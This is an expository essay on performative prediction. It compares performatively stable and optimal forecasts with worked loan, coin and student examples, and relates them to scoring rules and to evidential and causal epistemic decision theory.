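# Performative prediction as a model of credences that affect their own accuracy

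## Forecasts that change what they forecast, and how accuracy is scored

A performative prediction helps to cause or prevent the event it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which set up the framework that machine learning now uses for the subject, begins with the example of a bank. The bank estimates that a loan applicant has a high risk of default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and raises the risk further. The bank's estimate may have fitted its past customers well, but it is wrong for this applicant because it leaves out the effect of the high rate.

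A forecast can raise or lower its own accuracy. In their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a video site that predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. Traffic forecasts tend to make themselves less accurate, because drivers who hear that a road is clear switch to it and fill it up.

When a forecast changes the outcome it predicts, "accurate" can mean two things. The bank might look for an estimate that is right about the borrower as changed by that estimate, or for the estimate with the smallest error after all its effects. In general, these are not the same number. Machine learning researchers have a name for each. Philosophers have a closely related dispute about beliefs, which can also change the facts that make them accurate. Both fields measure accuracy in the same way in these discussions.

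### Scoring a credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who is 70% sure that it will rain tomorrow has credence 0.7 in rain. A state of the world, or state, settles whether each proposition in question is true or false. If the only proposition is "this applicant will default", there are two states.

The ideal credence in a true proposition is 1 and in a false one 0, and the usual measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance from that ideal. This is the Brier loss: (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, where p is the credence or the forecast. Lower is better. Credence 0.7 in rain has a loss of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) puts a minus sign in front and treats the result as a score to maximise, which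 changes nothing of substance.)

Now suppose that the event has true probability q, whatever anyone says about it. The expected loss of forecast p is the loss in each state weighted by the probability of that state, and a line of algebra splits it in two:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term, q(1 − q), comes from the randomness of the event. It does not depend on p, and it is largest when q is one half and zero when the outcome is certain. The second term is the penalty for stating a number other than q. If an applicant's probability of default is 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 has the lowest expected loss, 0.21. The expected loss is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.1 or 0.5, and 0.30 for a forecast of 0.

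A scoring rule is strictly proper if, for every true probability q, reporting q is the only way to get the best expected score. Some sensible-looking rules are not strictly proper. If the penalty were the distance from the outcome instead of its square, the expected loss for the same applicant would be 0.3 + 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 0. A forecaster scored this way would do best to report zero for every probability below one half.

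The definition of strict propriety assumes that q stays fixed while p varies. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) accordingly describes such rules as proper "in the classical sense". Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, state outright the assumption that predictions cannot influence outcomes. Without this assumption, the argument for honesty fails. If the forecaster can move q by choosing p, the penalty q(1 − q) is no longer fixed, and she can lower it by making the outcome more certain. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that strictly proper rules can in this way give an expert a reason to manipulate the world with her prediction.

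### When the probability depends on the forecast

Let the response function f(p) be the probability of the event once someone has made forecast p. In the ordinary case, the forecast doesn't affect the probability, so f is constant.

For the loan, suppose that f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p (the numbers are invented). If the bank forecasts no risk and charges its lowest rate, the applicant still has a 0.1 chance of default. Every ten percentage points of predicted risk raise the interest rate enough to add five points of actual risk. The slope of f, here 0.5, is the sensitivity of the outcome to the forecast.

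A forecast of 0.4 produces a default risk of 0.3, so the bank has overestimated. A forecast of 0.2 produces a risk of exactly 0.2. A forecast p is a fixed point when the resulting risk f(p) equals p, so it is still correct after the forecaster has made it. Oesterheld and colleagues describe such a forecast as accurately reflecting what the expert believes once the prediction is out. It is the natural candidate for an honest forecast.

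Whether such a forecast has to exist is an old question in the social sciences. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Twenty years later the sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described the opposite pattern. In his parable, a rumour goes round in 1932 that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors queue to take out their money, and the bank fails. Merton reserved the phrase for a belief that is false at the start and becomes true through the behaviour it provokes, after which the prophet points to the outcome as proof that he was right all along. Merton also noted the "suicidal prophecy", which alters behaviour in such a way that it fails. He thought all this peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return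 of Halley's comet does nothing to its orbit. (Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, widens the class to anything that counts as an agent.)

The first formal answer came from two papers in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election polls, where voters may shift toward the predicted winner or toward the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which have no effect because nobody hears them, from public ones. They showed that a public prediction can still come true if the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the prediction. Simon's argument can be seen by plotting f(p) against p in a unit square, along with the diagonal where f(p) = p. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. If the curve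 is continuous, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and any forecast where they meet comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this conclusion to forecasts of many quantities at once.

This refutes Morgenstern's claim of impossibility, but the theorem shows only that a correct forecast exists, not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would need to know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe her. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a richer, general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues that the burden of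 Simon's proof rests on assumptions about society, not really on mathematics.

Much later, Perdomo (2025) supplied the missing procedure in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. The paper proves that a learner can efficiently find a predictor whose forecasts match the outcomes they induce, without knowing the response function and even if that function is discontinuous. The predictor may have to draw its forecasts at random, in which case they match the outcomes on average.

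### Stable and optimal predictors

A real bank deploys a predictor, a rule that turns what it knows about each applicant into a forecast for that applicant. The parameters θ specify the predictor. Perdomo and colleagues introduce D(θ), the distribution of data that results when people act on the predictions of θ. The data consist of outcomes and features, such as income or repayment history. Features can shift as well as outcomes, because applicants may change their features to suit the rule. D(θ) depends only on θ, so deploying the same predictor again gives the same distribution. The bank does not usually know how D varies with θ, and it sees only the data that come from predictors it has used.

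The useful device here is to let one predictor generate the data and score another on them. Perdomo and colleagues call the result the decoupled performative risk:

DPR(θ, θ′) = the expected loss of θ′ on data drawn from D(θ)

The first argument produces the data and the second is scored. A bank that keeps its old model in charge of interest rates, and tries out a new model on the same customers, is estimating DPR(old, new). Each predictor's risk on its own data, DPR(θ, θ), is its performative risk. The two kinds of good predictor are then:

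- θ is **performatively stable** if DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′) for every θ′.
- θ is **performatively optimal** if DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ′, θ′) for every θ′.

A predictor is stable if no rival would have a lower loss in the world the predictor has brought about. It is optimal if no rival would have a lower loss in the world that rival would bring about than the predictor has in its own. Formally, the definitions differ only by a prime on the first argument of the right-hand side.

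The loan shows how much hangs on it. With one applicant and the Brier loss, the decoupled risk of a forecast p′, when forecast p has set the interest rate, is f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p′ − f(p))². For two possible interest rates this gives:

| Forecast that sets the rate | Resulting risk of default | Loss of forecast 0 | Loss of forecast 0.1 | Loss of forecast 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
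| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

If the bank sets the rate using a forecast of 0.2, the best forecast is also 0.2, so 0.2 is stable. If it sets the rate using a forecast of 0, it would have done better to forecast 0.1, so 0 is not stable. When a forecaster is free to name any number, the best forecast for a world with default risk f(p) is f(p) itself. A forecast p is therefore stable exactly when f(p) = p, which is why the stable forecast here is the fixed point from before. A predictor of limited form, such as a straight line fitted to income, can be stable and still be wrong about many people, because it only has to be the best predictor of that form.

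But when each forecast is scored on its own data, the forecast of 0 has a loss of 0.10 and the forecast of 0.2 has a loss of 0.16. The loss of any forecast p on its own data is 0.1 + 0.3p, so 0 is the performatively optimal forecast. The bank therefore gets its best accuracy score by forecasting no chance of default for an applicant who has a one in ten chance of defaulting.

That suits the applicant, who gets a cheap loan. For a riskier applicant, with f(p) = 0.4 + 0.5p, the fixed point is 0.8, again with a loss of 0.16. The optimal forecast is 1, which raises the risk of default to 0.9 and lowers the loss to 0.10. The Brier loss contains no term for the applicant's welfare, so pushing her towards certain default improves the score in the same way as pushing her towards certain repayment, by reducing the term f(p)(1 − f(p)). A fixed point removes the other term, (p − f(p))², but doesn't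 necessarily make this one small. An optimal forecast accepts some error to make the borrower more predictable.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two routes to a low loss learning and steering. Suppose the bank currently forecasts 0.2 for the first applicant and considers switching to 0. On existing data, the switch raises the loss from 0.16 to 0.20, so it is a mistake as far as learning goes. The lower forecast then reduces the interest rate, which makes the applicant safer and cuts the loss from 0.20 to 0.10. This second change is steering, and it is larger than the first, so the switch lowers the loss overall.

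The 1954 papers did not need to distinguish stable from optimal predictors, because their outcome was a definite quantity, such as a price, and a prediction that matches it exactly has no error to reduce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner attribute the difference between the two kinds of predictor to dropping the assumption that perfect prediction is possible. In the loan example, chance alone is enough to produce it. Perdomo constructs an extreme case in which a predictor's forecasts match outcomes well enough to pass any test, yet its performative risk is at least as high as that of every predictor in the comparison class.

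Stable predictors are also easier to recognise than optimal ones. To check for stability, a bank collects data under its current predictor, fits a new one, and sees whether the new one does any better. Repeating that step is ordinary retraining, which under certain conditions settles on a stable predictor. No comparable check exists for optimality, because data gathered under one predictor generally do not show how another would perform once deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictors to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Merton's prophet is in an echo chamber of this kind when he cites the bank failure he predicted as proof that he was right.

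### The same problem for beliefs

A forecast can change what it forecasts even if nobody publishes it. Another of Merton's examples is a student who is convinced that he will fail an examination, spends his time worrying instead of studying, and fails. Here the response function f takes the student's credence p that he will fail and gives his chance of failing, f(p).

Epistemic utility theory, a branch of philosophy, treats credences as options to choose among and, in most versions, ranks them by accuracy. Its standard arguments compare credences in each possible state of the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this comparison is plausible only under act-state independence, meaning that adopting a credence does not influence which state is actual. The student's case violates this condition, so his credence can be judged in two ways.

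States-fixed evaluation measures the credence's accuracy in each possible state as if the state did not depend on the credence. The student compares the credences he could have while holding fixed the facts about the examination, or his probabilities for those facts.

Consequentialist evaluation measures the accuracy of each credence he could adopt against the examination result that adopting it would help to cause.

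## A biased coin: the gap between the stable and the optimal predictor

In the loan example, the forecast with the lowest loss was either 0 or 1. Perdomo and colleagues introduce stable and optimal predictors with a milder case, where the forecast with the lowest loss goes only a little beyond the honest one.

A forecaster has to predict whether a coin will land heads. Before each toss she sees a feature x, which is either 1 or −1. Coins with x = 1 lean towards heads, and coins with x = −1 lean equally far towards tails. Her forecast p affects the coin's probability of heads, q:

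p = 1/2 + θx

q = 1/2 + μx + εθx

She chooses θ, how far she departs from even odds. The number μ is the coin's own lean, and ε is the sensitivity. If ε is zero, this is ordinary prediction and the best θ is μ. In the example below, μ and ε are both 0.2 and x is 1, so the response function is f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p. Coins with x = −1 are the mirror image.

### Two answers for one coin

To find the stable parameter, suppose that the forecaster is already using some θ. Heads then has probability 1/2 + (μ + εθ)x. With that probability held fixed, the best forecast is the probability itself, so retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ. A stable θ is one that retraining leaves alone:

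θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε)

For the optimal parameter, the forecaster has to let q move as she varies θ. The loss is again q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Here the first term equals 1/4 − (μ + εθ)² and the second equals (θ − μ − εθ)². When she adds them, the squares of μ + εθ cancel:

loss = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

As long as ε is below one half, this is a parabola with a lowest point. Its slope, −2μ + 2(1 − 2ε)θ, is zero at

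θ = μ/(1 − 2ε)

With the chosen numbers, the stable θ is 0.25 and the optimal θ is one third. The table compares these two forecasts with three others.

| Forecast p | Probability of heads q | Randomness q(1 − q) | Penalty (p − q)² | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.740 | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
| 0.75 (stable) | 0.750 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 0.833 (optimal) | 0.767 | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |
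| 0.90 | 0.780 | 0.1716 | 0.0144 | 0.1860 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.1600 | 0.0400 | 0.2000 |

The forecast of 0.833 is wrong by almost seven percentage points but scores better than the correct forecast of 0.75. By exaggerating, the forecaster pushes the coin further towards heads, which makes it easier to predict. This lowers her expected loss by 0.0086, while the error in her forecast raises it by 0.0044.

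Some exaggeration always lowers the expected loss here, because the penalty is a square. A small step away from the honest forecast adds almost no penalty, while the coin's randomness falls in proportion to the size of the step. Moving from 0.75 to 0.76 lowers the first term by about 0.001 and raises the penalty by only 0.00006. The penalty grows faster as the forecast moves further out, and beyond 0.833 each additional step raises it by more than the first term falls.

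The direction of the distortion depends on the sign of ε. If ε were −0.2, so that a forecast of heads made heads less likely, the stable θ would be 0.167 and the optimal θ 0.143. The forecaster would then do best to understate the coin's lean, because a more extreme forecast would move the coin closer to even odds.

The formula for the loss also explains the loan example, where the response function had slope 0.5. At that slope the squared term disappears and the loss becomes a straight line, so its lowest point must be at an end of the scale.

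Retraining leads away from the optimal forecast. Suppose the forecaster starts at 0.833, collects data, and finds that heads comes up 76.7% of the time. On those data, a forecast of 0.767 would have cut her loss from 0.1833 to 0.1789, so she switches. The lower forecast then changes the coin's bias, and her actual loss rises to 0.1860. If she keeps retraining, her loss rises each round and approaches 0.1875, even though each new forecast fits the existing data better than the previous one.

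### When retraining settles down

If the first forecast is 0.5, repeated retraining on the coin gives forecasts of 0.7, 0.74, 0.748 and 0.7496. Each is a fifth as far from 0.75 as the one before. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way to a single stable predictor whenever the sensitivity is below γ/β, where γ and β are properties of the loss function.

A predictor with many parameters changes a whole distribution of data, so sensitivity needs a more general definition. Perdomo and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. A distribution map D is ε-sensitive if the earth mover's distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is never more than ε times the distance between θ and θ′.

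The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change. If a loss is γ-strongly convex, moving a distance d away from the best-fitting parameters raises the expected loss by at least γd²/2. When γ is high, even parameters close to the best ones fit the data much worse.

The constant β limits how strongly a change in the data can affect the predictor. It does this by bounding changes in the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest. If a loss is β-jointly smooth, its gradient changes by at most β for each unit a data point moves, and by at most β for each unit the parameters move.

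The proof compares two predictors before and after one round of retraining. If they start a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart, so the gradients on those data differ by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, the two new best fits are at most βεd/γ apart. When εβ/γ is below 1, every round therefore brings the predictors closer together, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem there is exactly one stable predictor, to which retraining converges from any starting point. Retraining takes at most log(R/δ)/(1 − εβ/γ) rounds to get from an initial distance R to within δ of the stable predictor. For the coin, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1, and the distance is multiplied by ε each round.

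Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is dropped. If the loss is linear in θ, and so not strongly convex, retraining can jump between the two extreme parameter values forever, however small ε is. It can also oscillate forever if the loss is strongly convex but has a kink, where the gradient changes abruptly. If the loss is squared error, the outcome is 1 + εθ and θ has no upper limit, then no stable point exists at ε = 1, and θ generally diverges to infinity when ε is above 1. The linear case differs from ordinary supervised learning, where strong convexity usually makes training faster but a merely convex loss still leads to the best predictor eventually.

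These counterexamples are worst cases, and retraining can converge even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Perdomo and colleagues saw this in a simulation of credit scoring. They fitted a logistic regression to predict default using public records of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Simulated applicants then adjusted three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. A parameter ε set how easily they could change these features. Their chance of default stayed the same, so the model's predictions affected only the features.

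Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. Perdomo and colleagues also tried a slower procedure, taking a single gradient step between deployments instead of refitting fully. It also converged for small values of ε, although none of the values tested met the condition they had proved for it, which was stricter than the one for full retraining. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later showed that gradient steps converge under the same condition as full retraining, ε below γ/β, even if the learner gets just one new data point each time.

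*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that, under the original assumptions, plain retraining cannot converge faster than the known rate. It then achieves a faster rate by reusing data from earlier deployments. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies the case where only part of the data responds to the predictor. If half of the data never responds, retraining still converges at up to twice the original sensitivity threshold.

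Above the threshold, stable predictors still exist if the loss is convex and the parameters have a bounded range, but methods other than retraining may also struggle to find them. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable predictor is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. Computer scientists call such problems PPAD-complete and do not expect fast algorithms for them. The result holds even for squared loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters, as in the coin example. The difficulty comes from having many parameters. With a single forecast and a continuous response function, a search along Simon's curve easily finds a fixed point.

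Anagnostides and colleagues consider adding a penalty on large parameters to raise γ until the condition holds, but warn that this may destroy the equilibria worth finding. The coin shows a mild form of this problem. Adding a penalty of θ² to its loss moves the stable forecast from 0.75 to 0.61, but the probability of heads is then 0.72, so the forecast no longer matches it.

Exactly at the threshold, however, there is an efficient method, which Anagnostides and colleagues found for a learner who knows how the data respond to every predictor. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) extends this result to learners who have only a finite sample of data from each predictor they deploy.

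All results that use ε assume that a small change in the predictor produces a small change in the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that this often fails when people act on a cut-off. If a bank refuses everyone whose predicted risk is above 0.3, a tiny change in that prediction can turn an approval into a refusal, so no finite ε bounds the response.

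### How far apart the two predictors can be

Perdomo and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the distance between stable and optimal predictors. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and the distribution map is ε-sensitive, every stable θ lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal θ, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

The argument compares what a forecaster loses by leaving the stable predictor with what she can gain by influencing the data. Let d be the distance between the stable and optimal predictors. On the data that the stable predictor produces, the optimal predictor's loss is higher by at least γd²/2, because of the curvature of the loss. It can make up for this only by producing data that are easier to predict. Those data differ from the stable predictor's data by at most εd, so they reduce its loss by at most Lεd. The optimal predictor has to recover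 its whole initial disadvantage, so γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, and therefore d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

For the coin, with forecasts kept between 0 and 1, L is 1 and γ is 2. The theorem therefore implies that the two values of θ are at most 0.2 apart, and the actual distance is 0.083.

But the guarantee can be uninformative. Suppose a coin is fair when left alone (μ = 0) and follows forecasts closely (ε = 0.8). Since ε is below 1, retraining converges, in this case to a forecast of 0.5. This forecast is honest, but its loss of 0.25 is higher than that of any other forecast. A forecast of 1 would give heads a probability of 0.9 and have a loss of only 0.10. A forecast of 0 would have the same loss, because it would give tails a probability of 0.9. The bound puts the optimal forecast within 0.8 of the stable one, but every forecast between 0 and 1 is already within 0.5 of it.

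Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the difference in loss between the stable and the optimal predictor can be arbitrarily large, given a suitable loss function. In their construction, the outcome is εθ and the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². The stable point is always θ = 0. When ε is above γ/(2β), the coefficient of θ² is negative, so the stable point has the highest risk of any predictor. Retraining still converges to it if ε is below γ/β.

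The same halved threshold appears in Miller and colleagues' main theorem, which gives conditions for the performative risk to be convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no false low points to trap a search. Convexity of the loss alone does not ensure this, so they add a condition called mixture dominance. Take two predictors and a third whose parameters are a weighted average of theirs. Any fixed predictor's loss on the data that the third produces must be no higher than the same weighted average of its losses on the data from the first two. If this holds and ε is at most γ/(2β), the performative risk is convex. The coin satisfies mixture dominance because its probability of heads changes linearly with θ, and its threshold is ε = 1/2, where the squared term disappeared from the loss formula.

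For some kinds of response, the risk is convex however strongly the prediction affects the outcome. One of Miller and colleagues' examples is a forecast of the winning margin in an election. Predicting a large margin keeps people at home, and the result shifts linearly with the prediction.

A convex risk makes the optimal predictor easier to find, but that predictor can still be far from the stable one. Miller and colleagues show this with a quantity whose mean is fixed at μ and whose standard deviation is ε times the forecast. The stable forecast is μ, whatever ε is, and the optimal forecast is μ/(1 + ε²). If μ is 10 and ε is 0.5, the honest, stable forecast of 10 has an expected squared error of 25, and the optimal forecast of 8 has an expected squared error of 20. The lower forecast is off by 2 on average, but it reduces the standard deviation from 5 to 4. For a given nonzero ε, the gap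 between the two forecasts grows in proportion to μ, so it can be arbitrarily large.

### Finding an optimal predictor

To find the optimal predictor, a forecaster needs to know how her loss would change if she altered θ and the data shifted in response. This rate of change has two parts. The first is the change in loss on the existing data, which she can calculate. The second comes from the shift in the data, which she can't calculate without the distribution map. Retraining ignores the second part. At the coin's stable point, the first part is zero and the second is −0.1, so increasing θ would lower the loss.

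One remedy is derivative-free optimisation, in which the learner deploys slightly altered versions of her predictor, compares the resulting losses, and moves in the direction that lowered the loss. Miller and colleagues note that this finds the optimum if the performative risk is convex, but slowly. For a predictor with d parameters, getting within Δ of the lowest possible loss takes on the order of d²/Δ² samples.

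They propose a quicker two-stage method for when the predictor shifts the data linearly. The learner first deploys randomly chosen predictors and estimates from the results how the data respond. She then calculates the best predictor from this estimate, without further deployments. When the data have about as many dimensions as the predictor has parameters, the number of samples needed falls to the order of d/Δ.

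The forecaster could announce 0.5 for a long run of coin tosses with x = 1 and see 70% heads, then announce 1 and see 80%. If she knows that the response is a straight line, these two points determine f, and she can compute the optimal forecast of 0.833 without having tried it. Both announcements are dishonest forecasts that she makes to learn how the coin reacts.

Miller and colleagues tested these methods on the credit-scoring simulator. At ε = 0.0001, the derivative-free and two-stage methods were both clearly more accurate than two forms of retraining by stochastic gradient descent. They take this as evidence that stable predictors perform worse even when performative effects are weak. That inference is doubtful, because the stable and optimal classifiers should nearly coincide when the response is so weak, and slow convergence of the retraining methods may account for some of the difference.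 The comparison at ε = 100 is better evidence, because the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy there while the retraining methods stopped improving early. The derivative-free method failed at ε = 100 despite extensive tuning, and even at ε = 0.0001 it had not fully converged after a million samples, whereas the two-stage method had needed a few thousand.

The simulator suits the two-stage method, because its applicants shift their features by exactly ε times the parameters. If the learner has no such model of the shift and the performative risk is not convex, a local search can end at a predictor that is better only than similar ones. Jagadeesan and colleagues address this case with techniques from bandit problems, in which a gambler has to find the best of many slot machines by playing them. A forecaster learns more from each deployment than the gambler does from each play, because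 she sees all the resulting data, not just her score, and can calculate how any other predictor would have done on them. Using a limit on the sensitivity, she can then work out how much better or worse that predictor could do on the data its own deployment would produce, and rule out many candidates without deploying them.

Zhao (2022), in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*, objects that this approach still requires exploring the whole parameter space, which is often impractical. Zhao looks instead for weaker conditions under which gradual descent works. These conditions concern only the data that the optimal predictor produces, so they are easier to meet than strong convexity everywhere. However, the main theorems also assume that the optimal predictor is stable. If the coin has any bias of its own, the optimal predictor is stable only when the forecast has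 no effect.

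## How the two predictors match positions in epistemic decision theory

Suppose Merton's student responds to his own worry as the first loan applicant responds to the bank's forecast. If he has credence p that he will fail the examination, his chance of failing is f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p. Consequentialist evaluation scores each credence he could adopt against the chance of failing that it would give him. Performative optimality scores forecasts in the same way, so his best credence is the same as the bank's best forecast, 0. With that credence, he has a 0.1 chance of failing and an expected loss of 0.10.

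States-fixed evaluation resembles performative stability, since both compare alternatives while holding the world fixed. But they differ in which probabilities they use to calculate expected loss. A stable predictor has the lowest expected loss on D(θ), the data distribution that it produces, whereas epistemic utility theory usually calculates expected loss from the believer's own credences.

### Why states-fixed evaluation is not enough

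Suppose the student has a credence of 0.6. Judging by that credence, he expects it to have a loss of 0.24 and a credence of 0.4 to have a loss of 0.28, so he sees no reason to change. In general, someone with credence p expects another credence p′ to have a loss of

p(1 − p) + (p′ − p)²

This is the usual formula for the expected Brier loss, with p in place of the true probability. The loss is lowest when p′ = p, so whatever credence the student has, he expects it to be more accurate than any other. The same is true of credences in many propositions at once, as long as they are coherent, that is, they obey the axioms of probability.

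But a credence of 0.6 gives the student a 0.4 chance of failing, and given that chance, a credence of 0.4 has a lower expected loss.

| Credence in failing | Loss he expects, judging by that credence | Chance of failing it gives him | Expected loss at that chance | Lowest possible loss at that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
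| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

All four credences pass the states-fixed test, even certainty of failing. A student who is certain he will fail expects a perfect accuracy score but gets the worst one in the table. Only 0.2 is stable, because it is the only credence for which the last two columns agree.

Some arguments in epistemic utility theory use dominance instead of expectations. One set of credences dominates another if it is closer to the truth in every possible state. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, recounts how the philosopher James Joyce used this idea to argue that credences should be coherent. If the student has credence 0.6 in failing and 0.6 in passing, his total loss is 0.52 whatever happens, while credences of 0.5 in each would give a loss of 0.50. Joyce proved that, for a range of accuracy measures, some alternative dominates any incoherent set of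 credences. But no alternative dominates a coherent set, so this version of states-fixed evaluation can't single out 0.2 either.

Doing that takes a further requirement: the student's credence must equal his chance of failing given that he holds that credence, or p = f(p). One justification is David Lewis's Principal Principle, by which someone who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to that chance. A student who knows f and his own credence can work out his chance of failing, so the principle rules out every credence except 0.2. The bank doesn't need such a principle because its data already reflect the chances.

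A student who follows the requirement arrives at 0.2 without comparing any losses. Strict propriety adds only that a credence equal to the chance also has the lowest expected loss at that chance, so the stable credence and the honest one coincide.

### Evidential and causal theories

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2013), in *Epistemic Decision Theory*, explored what happens when epistemic utility theory takes over the rules that decision theorists apply to practical choices. Each rule weights the loss a credence p would have if an event happened, (1 − p)², and the loss it would have if the event didn't happen, p². As Carr sets them out, the rules differ in the probability they use for the event:

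- States-fixed evaluation uses the believer's present probability for the event, whichever credence she is considering.
- The evidential theory uses the probability of the event given that she adopts p.
- The causal theory uses the probability that the event would happen if she adopted p. To find it, she considers various dependency hypotheses, each a full account of how the facts depend causally on what she does, and weights them by how probable she thinks they are.

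The evidential and causal theories disagree only when a credence is a sign of something it doesn't cause. Suppose the student no longer worries himself into failing. Instead, a tutor who can predict his credence perfectly set the examination yesterday. If she predicted a credence of p, she chose a paper that he has a 0.1 + 0.5p chance of failing. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, the standard test case for the two theories, in which someone has already acted on a reliable prediction of what you will do.

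The evidential theory still recommends a credence of 0, because adopting it would be a sign that the paper is easy. On the causal theory, the student can't affect a paper that already exists, so his best credence is his present estimate of his chance of failing. If he expects to end up with a credence of 0.6, he thinks the tutor has set a paper he has a 0.4 chance of failing, so he should adopt 0.4. But once he notices that he is settling on 0.4, he has to conclude that the tutor foresaw 0.4. That makes his chance of failing 0.3, so the causal theory's advice changes to 0.3 as he tries to follow it.

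Greaves also considers a deliberational version of the causal theory, in which the believer keeps updating her view of what she will come to believe. This version permits only a credence at which further updating no longer changes that view. If the student moves each time to the credence that looks best, he goes from 0.6 to 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and so on towards 0.2. A bank that started with a forecast of 0.6 and retrained repeatedly would go through the same numbers. In the tutor's case, the deliberational causal theory therefore picks out the stable credence.

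### Forecasting as a game

Oesterheld and colleagues match the evidential theory to performative optimality and the deliberational causal theory to stability. They explain the match with a two-player game they call the oracle game. The first player chooses a forecast p, and her score depends on how well p fits a distribution q. The second player chooses q, and his score depends on how well q fits f(p).

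In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. With a strictly proper score, the first player's best choice is p = q and the second player's is q = f(p), so p = f(p). The equilibria are therefore exactly the fixed points of f. With the student's numbers, both players choose 0.2.

The result changes if the first player must commit to a forecast before the second player chooses. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, and Oesterheld and colleagues credit its use here to Perdomo and colleagues. The first player knows that q will be f(p), so she chooses the forecast p with the lowest loss against f(p), which is the performatively optimal one. With the student's numbers, she chooses 0 and the second player responds with 0.1. That pair is not a Nash equilibrium, because she would prefer to change her forecast to 0.1 if the second player's choice stayed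 at 0.1.

The game a forecaster is in depends on how her forecast is connected to the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues obtain the Nash version by assuming that the forecaster uses causal decision theory and believes that her forecast has no causal influence on f(p), although the two are linked. She can then ratify only a fixed point, meaning that no other forecast would still seem best to her once she had made it. The tutor's examination fits this assumption. Oesterheld and colleagues give public predictions about the stock market as an example of performative prediction, but these do not fit the assumption, because traders read the forecast and then buy or sell. In that case, a forecaster who uses causal decision theory will realise that she moves first and will choose the optimal forecast.

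The original student is in the same position as her, because his worrying stops him from studying. He is sure that a credence of 0 would give him a 0.1 chance of failing and that a credence of 0.2 would give him a 0.2 chance, so the causal theory scores each credence p against f(p), just as the evidential theory does. Deliberation doesn't change this, because learning what he is inclined to believe gives him no new information about how his result depends on what he believes.

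| How he evaluates credences | His worry makes him fail | The tutor foresaw his credence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential theory | 0 (optimal) | 0 (optimal) |
| Causal theory | 0 (optimal) | Depends on what he expects to believe |
| Deliberational causal theory | 0 (optimal) | 0.2 (stable) |
| States-fixed evaluation | Any coherent credence | Any coherent credence |
| States-fixed evaluation, with credence equal to chance | 0.2 (stable) | 0.2 (stable) |

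Performative prediction belongs in the middle column. Perdomo and colleagues describe D(θ) as the distribution that results from a "do-intervention", which in the study of causation means setting a quantity from outside and following its effects, while ignoring whatever would normally determine it. A predictor's performative risk is then the loss it would cause itself to have if the bank deployed it, so a causal consequentialist would minimise performative risk.

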